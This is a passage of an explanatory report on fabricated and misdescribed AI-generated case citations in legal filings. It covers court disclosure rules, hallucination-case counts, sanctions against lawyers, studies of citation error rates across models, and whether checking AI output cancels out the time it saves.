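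Judges have not settled whether AI use in filings needs its own rules. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit proposed a certification rule in 2023 and dropped it in June 2024, noting that existing rules already required careful checking. Conley concluded in 2025 that such orders were waning. In April 2026, however, Michelle Yeary wrote on the Drug & Device Law blog that many were still in use. One New York judge requires a detailed account of how the filer verified the output, and several judges elsewhere ban AI from filings, some with exceptions for ordinary search tools. Yeary did not survey every court, so her list cannot show whether the number of orders is rising.

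Florida went from local certification orders to a statewide ban on such orders within six months. In January 2026, the state trial courts for Miami-Dade and Broward counties began requiring anyone who used generative AI in a filing to disclose it and certify that they had independently verified the citations. Esquire Solutions' *Florida Trial Courts Demand Disclosure of AI Use in Pleadings* gives the wording of both certificates. Neither specifies traditional databases, as Starr's certificate does, so a careless lawyer might think that checking citations with a second chatbot counts as independent verification. Penalties ranged from striking the filing to contempt proceedings and referral for discipline, according to the Jacksonville Daily Record's *Courts have their eyes on artificial intelligence*.

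In May, both courts issued new orders requiring lawyers to personally verify AI-generated citations, as WLRN reported in *Broward, Miami Dade courts issue order transparency on AI usage* (2026). Nine days later, on 28 May, the state's supreme court amended its general rule on signatures. Anyone who signs a filing now represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited", and courts can penalize violations. According to the NY Daily Record (2026), the main aim was to replace the varied local orders with one statewide rule. In June, the Florida Supreme Court (2026) barred state courts from imposing their own AI disclosure or certification requirements.

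The Florida rule gives Grossman, Grimm and Brown much of what they wanted, since it is uniform and applies whether or not the filer used AI. It also goes further than the old rules by stating outright that the cases must exist. Unlike Starr's order, it lets lawyers choose how to check them. The ban on local requirements does not bind federal courts, and a standing order from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida requires every filing to include a certification of whether AI was used. A lawyer in Orlando may therefore need an AI certificate in federal court but not in state court.

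## How the advice has held up since 2023

Courts are still finding invented cases in filings, though apparently less often than at the start of 2026. Robert reported on 23 November 2026 that Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, had identified 2,334 cases worldwide involving hallucinated material. He had logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth.

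### What the case counts can show

Charlotin began the database in April 2025, after realizing while teaching that there was little data on the subject. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, he normally includes a case only if a court has found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's allegation is not enough, though he makes exceptions for some decisions that discuss suspected AI use without confirming it.

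A fabricated citation enters the database only if somebody notices it, a court mentions it in a decision, and Charlotin finds that decision. His coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get. Nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI, so we can't calculate an error rate from his count.

Stanford researchers examined 127,518 complaints, the papers that open a civil suit, from four county courts in California and Oklahoma, as Brinsa recounts in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026). They estimated that lawyers in Santa Clara County used AI for roughly one complaint in 20 in 2024 and one in three by 2026. The estimate is fragile, since moving one detector's threshold changed the flagged share of a sample from roughly 10% to roughly 98%. Complaints also cite much less case law than briefs do. But if AI use in briefs has grown at anything like that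 pace, a falling number of cases means the share of AI-assisted filings that courts catch is falling even faster.

The decline is from a very high level. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases for all earlier years. Even if all of those dated from 2025, that year would have averaged 236 a quarter, well below the 376 in the third quarter of 2026. The fourth-quarter figure covers less than eight weeks, and Charlotin may still add decisions from that period. Decisions also come months after the filings they criticize. *Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026) is right that the cases "keep growing", because the total rises even when new cases arrive more slowly.

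Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the British barrister Matthew Lee (2026) provisionally classed 64 of his 100 entries as involving self-represented litigants and 18 as involving lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. He warned that these figures do not show which group makes more mistakes.

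Eliot's advice on reviewing drafts was for lawyers, the smaller group. He also warned in JURIST that chatbots give laypeople, the larger group, little sign that an answer is unreliable, and that warning has held up well. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson point out in *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) that people without lawyers often do not know that AI can invent cases, and that they lack access to commercial legal databases. New York state judges seem to take this into account. They were not imposing large fines on non-lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026).

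### Careless lawyers or faulty tools

An invented case reaches a judge only if the software generates it and the person filing it fails to check. A commentary in Above the Law, a legal news site, accepts that generative AI makes errors but says legal practitioners are at fault for fake cases in court filings. If so, the remedy is checking. Charlotin puts more emphasis on the software. He told Robert that hallucinations are "mostly a technical issue", and he largely credits better models and tools for the decline. He also thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

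The evidence on whether newer models hallucinate fewer citations is mixed. Liu and her colleagues gave the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight ChatGPT models released from late 2023 to late 2025, and checked more than 8,000 citations in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or its name did not match the reference. The rate fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. At that rate, a brief with 30 citations would contain about two hallucinated ones on average. The newer models also cited more cases per document, including more lesser-known cases, which are harder to check.

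These results undermine the idea that each new model is automatically safer, but they do not refute Charlotin, because the newest model tested came out in late 2025 and his quarterly counts fell in 2026. Tools can also improve without a better underlying model. Hicks describes a connector that lets several popular AI assistants look up cases in CourtListener instead of guessing, which addresses the lack of retrieval that produced *Varghese*.

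Lawyers' excuses have changed too. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) recounts that lawyers in the early cases repeatedly said they did not know AI could make things up. It argues that invented content is a foreseeable engineering risk, which makes ignorance a weaker excuse. Some lawyers now plead lack of time instead, and Liu and colleagues cite three such cases from 2025 and 2026. These lawyers already know they should check their citations, so advising them to do so gives them no new information.

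Eliot's instruction to review every draft closely fits the careless-lawyer explanation best, since it assumes the software will make mistakes. It is sensible under either explanation, because a lawyer cannot know which citations a tool has invented without checking them. But the falling counts are weak evidence that lawyers have taken such advice. If Charlotin is right about the models, fewer fake cases would reach the courts even if lawyers checked no more than they did in 2023. Separating the two effects would require data on how often lawyers check, which the database does not include.

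### Penalties since Mata

Joanne Couvrette sued her two brothers for $12 million over control of the family's Oregon winery. Her side filed three briefs containing 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*. After the defense flagged them, her lead lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, removed the false material and refiled. Judge Mark Clarke called this an attempted cover-up and found that the new versions still misstated the law. In December 2025, he dismissed the case permanently, calling it "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume".

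Mealey's reported in *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026) that most of the $110,000 was costs and attorney fees, which came to $94,704.38. The rest was Brigandi's fine of $15,500, about three times the penalty in Mata. The court ordered Tim Murphy, the local lawyer on the case, to pay 15% of the costs and fees for failing to participate meaningfully. Murphy said he had not written, reviewed, researched, signed or submitted the briefs. His penalty suggests that staying out of the work altogether is no safer than reading a brief for style, as LoDuca did in Mata.

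The defendants said Couvrette herself had probably used AI to draft the briefs, and her lawyers offered no evidence that she hadn't. Eliot had predicted that clients would bring their lawyers ideas from a chatbot. A lawyer may also need to check a finished draft that the client brings.

Other penalties have been much smaller. In February 2026, in the identity theft suit *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit ordered lawyer Heather Hersh to pay $2,500 for using AI to write much or all of a reply brief without verifying it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer to Pay $2,500 in Sanctions Over AI-Written Brief* (2026). The court saw no excuse for ignorance after so many news stories, training sessions and judicial warnings, and wrote that Hersh had "misled, evaded, and violated her duties", as Calvert recounts in *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026).

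A sanction in one state can also affect a lawyer's work in another. In 2025, a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned Michael Morgan, of the personal injury firm Morgan & Morgan, over motions citing eight cases that the firm's own AI platform had invented. In May 2026, a Massachusetts judge cited that episode when refusing to let him appear in a case there. Calvert also mentions that the prestigious New York firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologized to a bankruptcy judge in April 2026 for a filing with invented citations.

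An analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society found that 90% of the law firms in Charlotin's cases up to October 2025 were solo practices or small firms. Small firms may have fewer people to check citations, and some, like the one in Mata, have limited database subscriptions. But they also handle much ordinary litigation, so the figure alone does not show that their lawyers are more careless.

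### Real cases, false law

In *Fletcher* (2026), the Fifth Circuit wrote that the problem now often involves false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases, which are harder to recognize than fake cases. *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over the advance payment of legal fees, is an example.

In January 2026, the defendants in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* pointed out fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions in the plaintiffs' brief. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Richard Rollo, admitted the next day that he had used generative AI to revise the text and had not verified the citations. He filed a corrected brief, but according to Vice Chancellor Lori Will's 2026 order, it only deleted quotation marks and left the false descriptions of the law in place. For example, it still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil* for the principle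 that fiduciaries almost always have a financial stake aligned with the entities they serve. *Perconti* is a real decision about using corporate funds for personal benefit, but it does not state that principle. A lawyer would have to read the decision, not just confirm that it exists, to find the error.

Rollo chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, led its internal AI training and was running its trial of an AI search tool, which he used for the brief. Brinsa reports that he gave the citation checking to a junior attorney and a paralegal and did not verify the authorities himself. In November, Will ordered him to pay $2,500. She did not penalize the firm, which had trained more than 200 employees and already had a policy requiring an experienced lawyer to review AI output for accuracy and completeness.

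This fits poorly with Eliot's forecast that lawyers versed in AI would overtake the rest, since Rollo was versed in it by any ordinary measure. The firm's policy was also similar to Eliot's advice to review AI drafts closely. That advice was good, but Rollo didn't follow it despite being the lawyer best placed to do so.

Subtler errors are not new. The *Varghese* text misquoted a real Supreme Court decision. Charlotin's database also includes *USA v. Burke*, a Florida criminal case from May 2025 in which a lawyer's motion contained 13 false quotations from case law and misrepresented four decisions. The lawyer had used Westlaw's AI tools and a GPT model. It is unclear whether such errors are becoming more common or only more visible now that fewer cases are wholly invented. Opponents and judges have to read the cited decision to catch them, so many probably never reach the database, and the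 decline in recorded cases may overstate the improvement.

Legal AI tools marketed as hallucination-free can have the same problem. The legal scholar Daniel Ho and his colleagues asked legal AI tools about decisions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge invented as a lawyers' joke. One tool marketed this way offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case decided by someone else. Ho explained in Stanford Law School's *AI, Liability, and Hallucinations in a Changing Tech and Law Environment* (2025) that some companies counted an answer as free of hallucinations if the case it cited existed.

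AI can help find misdescribed cases, but not reliably enough to replace reading them. Liu and her colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs and gave GPT-5, a 2025 model, search tools to find them. It caught 84.4% of the errors overall, including 83.2% of the misrepresented holdings but only 52.8% of the wrong page references. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 55%, implying that about six in ten alarms were false. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) found that models were highly accurate overall when they compared claims with the full opinions, but that they sometimes confidently approved claims the opinions did not support.

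Eliot was right in 2023 to warn about more than invented cases. A false account of *Perconti* is a falsehood in his sense, and his remark that AI output reads fluently helps explain why nobody at the firm caught it. Some newer problems fit less easily into his four kinds of failure. Hicks cites research by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client did not need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Every sentence in such a brief could be accurate, so catching the weakness takes a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

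### Whether checking uses up the time saved

Eliot argued for adopting AI partly because it would greatly speed up drafting. Joshua Yuvaraj argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that lawyers will often spend the time they save on checking. He treats the net value of AI to a lawyer as the gain in efficiency minus the cost of verification, and he expects the gain and the cost to rise together. The more lawyers rely on AI, the more its mistakes can harm clients, so the more thoroughly lawyers have to check. In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he called this a hypothesis and applied it to research, drafting and document review, but accepted that AI can be useful in some contexts.

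Only the extra checking that AI requires should count against the time it saves, because a lawyer who wrote the brief without AI should also have read the cited cases. If a tool saves four hours on a brief with 30 citations, and checking each citation takes eight minutes, the checking cancels the saving only if all of it is extra. *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a reply to Yuvaraj published by the Canadian legal site Slaw, makes much the same point. It argues that lawyers already verify the work of juniors and experts, and that Yuvaraj has no data showing that AI-supplied cases take longer to verify than others. It adds that editing a decent draft is faster than starting from a blank page, and that using a general-purpose chatbot for legal research is negligence anyway.

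A reader answered in the comments that lawyers who research in the usual way never have to hunt for cases that don't exist, and that confirming a case doesn't exist can take quite a while. This is real extra work, but how much depends on the tool. A lawyer checking 30 citations would chase seven or eight bad ones at the 25% rate that Liu and her colleagues found for GPT-3.5 models, but usually none at the best GPT-4o model's rate. Misdescribed cases add work at either rate, because after reading one, the lawyer may have to find a replacement.

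The task matters at least as much. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) describes the burden of verification as light for low-stakes tasks and heavy for core legal work. Yuvaraj's objection therefore applies most strongly to using AI to find authority for a brief, and less to some of the uses Eliot recommended, such as putting a document into plain language.

Lawyers could save more time if they knew where a tool tends to fail. Formal Opinion 512 lets them check less when a tool has tested well, but *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that a lawyer who cannot run such tests must either verify everything or accept significant risk. Past experience is an uncertain guide because a model's performance can change even when its name does not. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) gives a more hopeful view of software that separates easy citations from difficult ones, which could reduce review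 time even if a lawyer still has to check the difficult ones.

Neither Yuvaraj nor his critic at Slaw measured how long the work takes with and without AI. In a Law360 Pulse survey that Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. That suggests they find AI useful, but not that it saves time once someone has properly checked the results. Ho, who helped measure the error rates of legal AI tools, nevertheless shares Eliot's forecast. He expects lawyers who know how to work effectively with AI to replace those who don't use it.

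Lawyers who avoid AI may still have to check its output. When filers don't verify their own citations, opposing lawyers, law clerks and judges have to do it, as happened in *Mata* and *Leiske*. *Is this Citation on Point?* suggests that *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 California appeals decision, may point toward a duty to verify an opponent's citations too, though the law is still developing.
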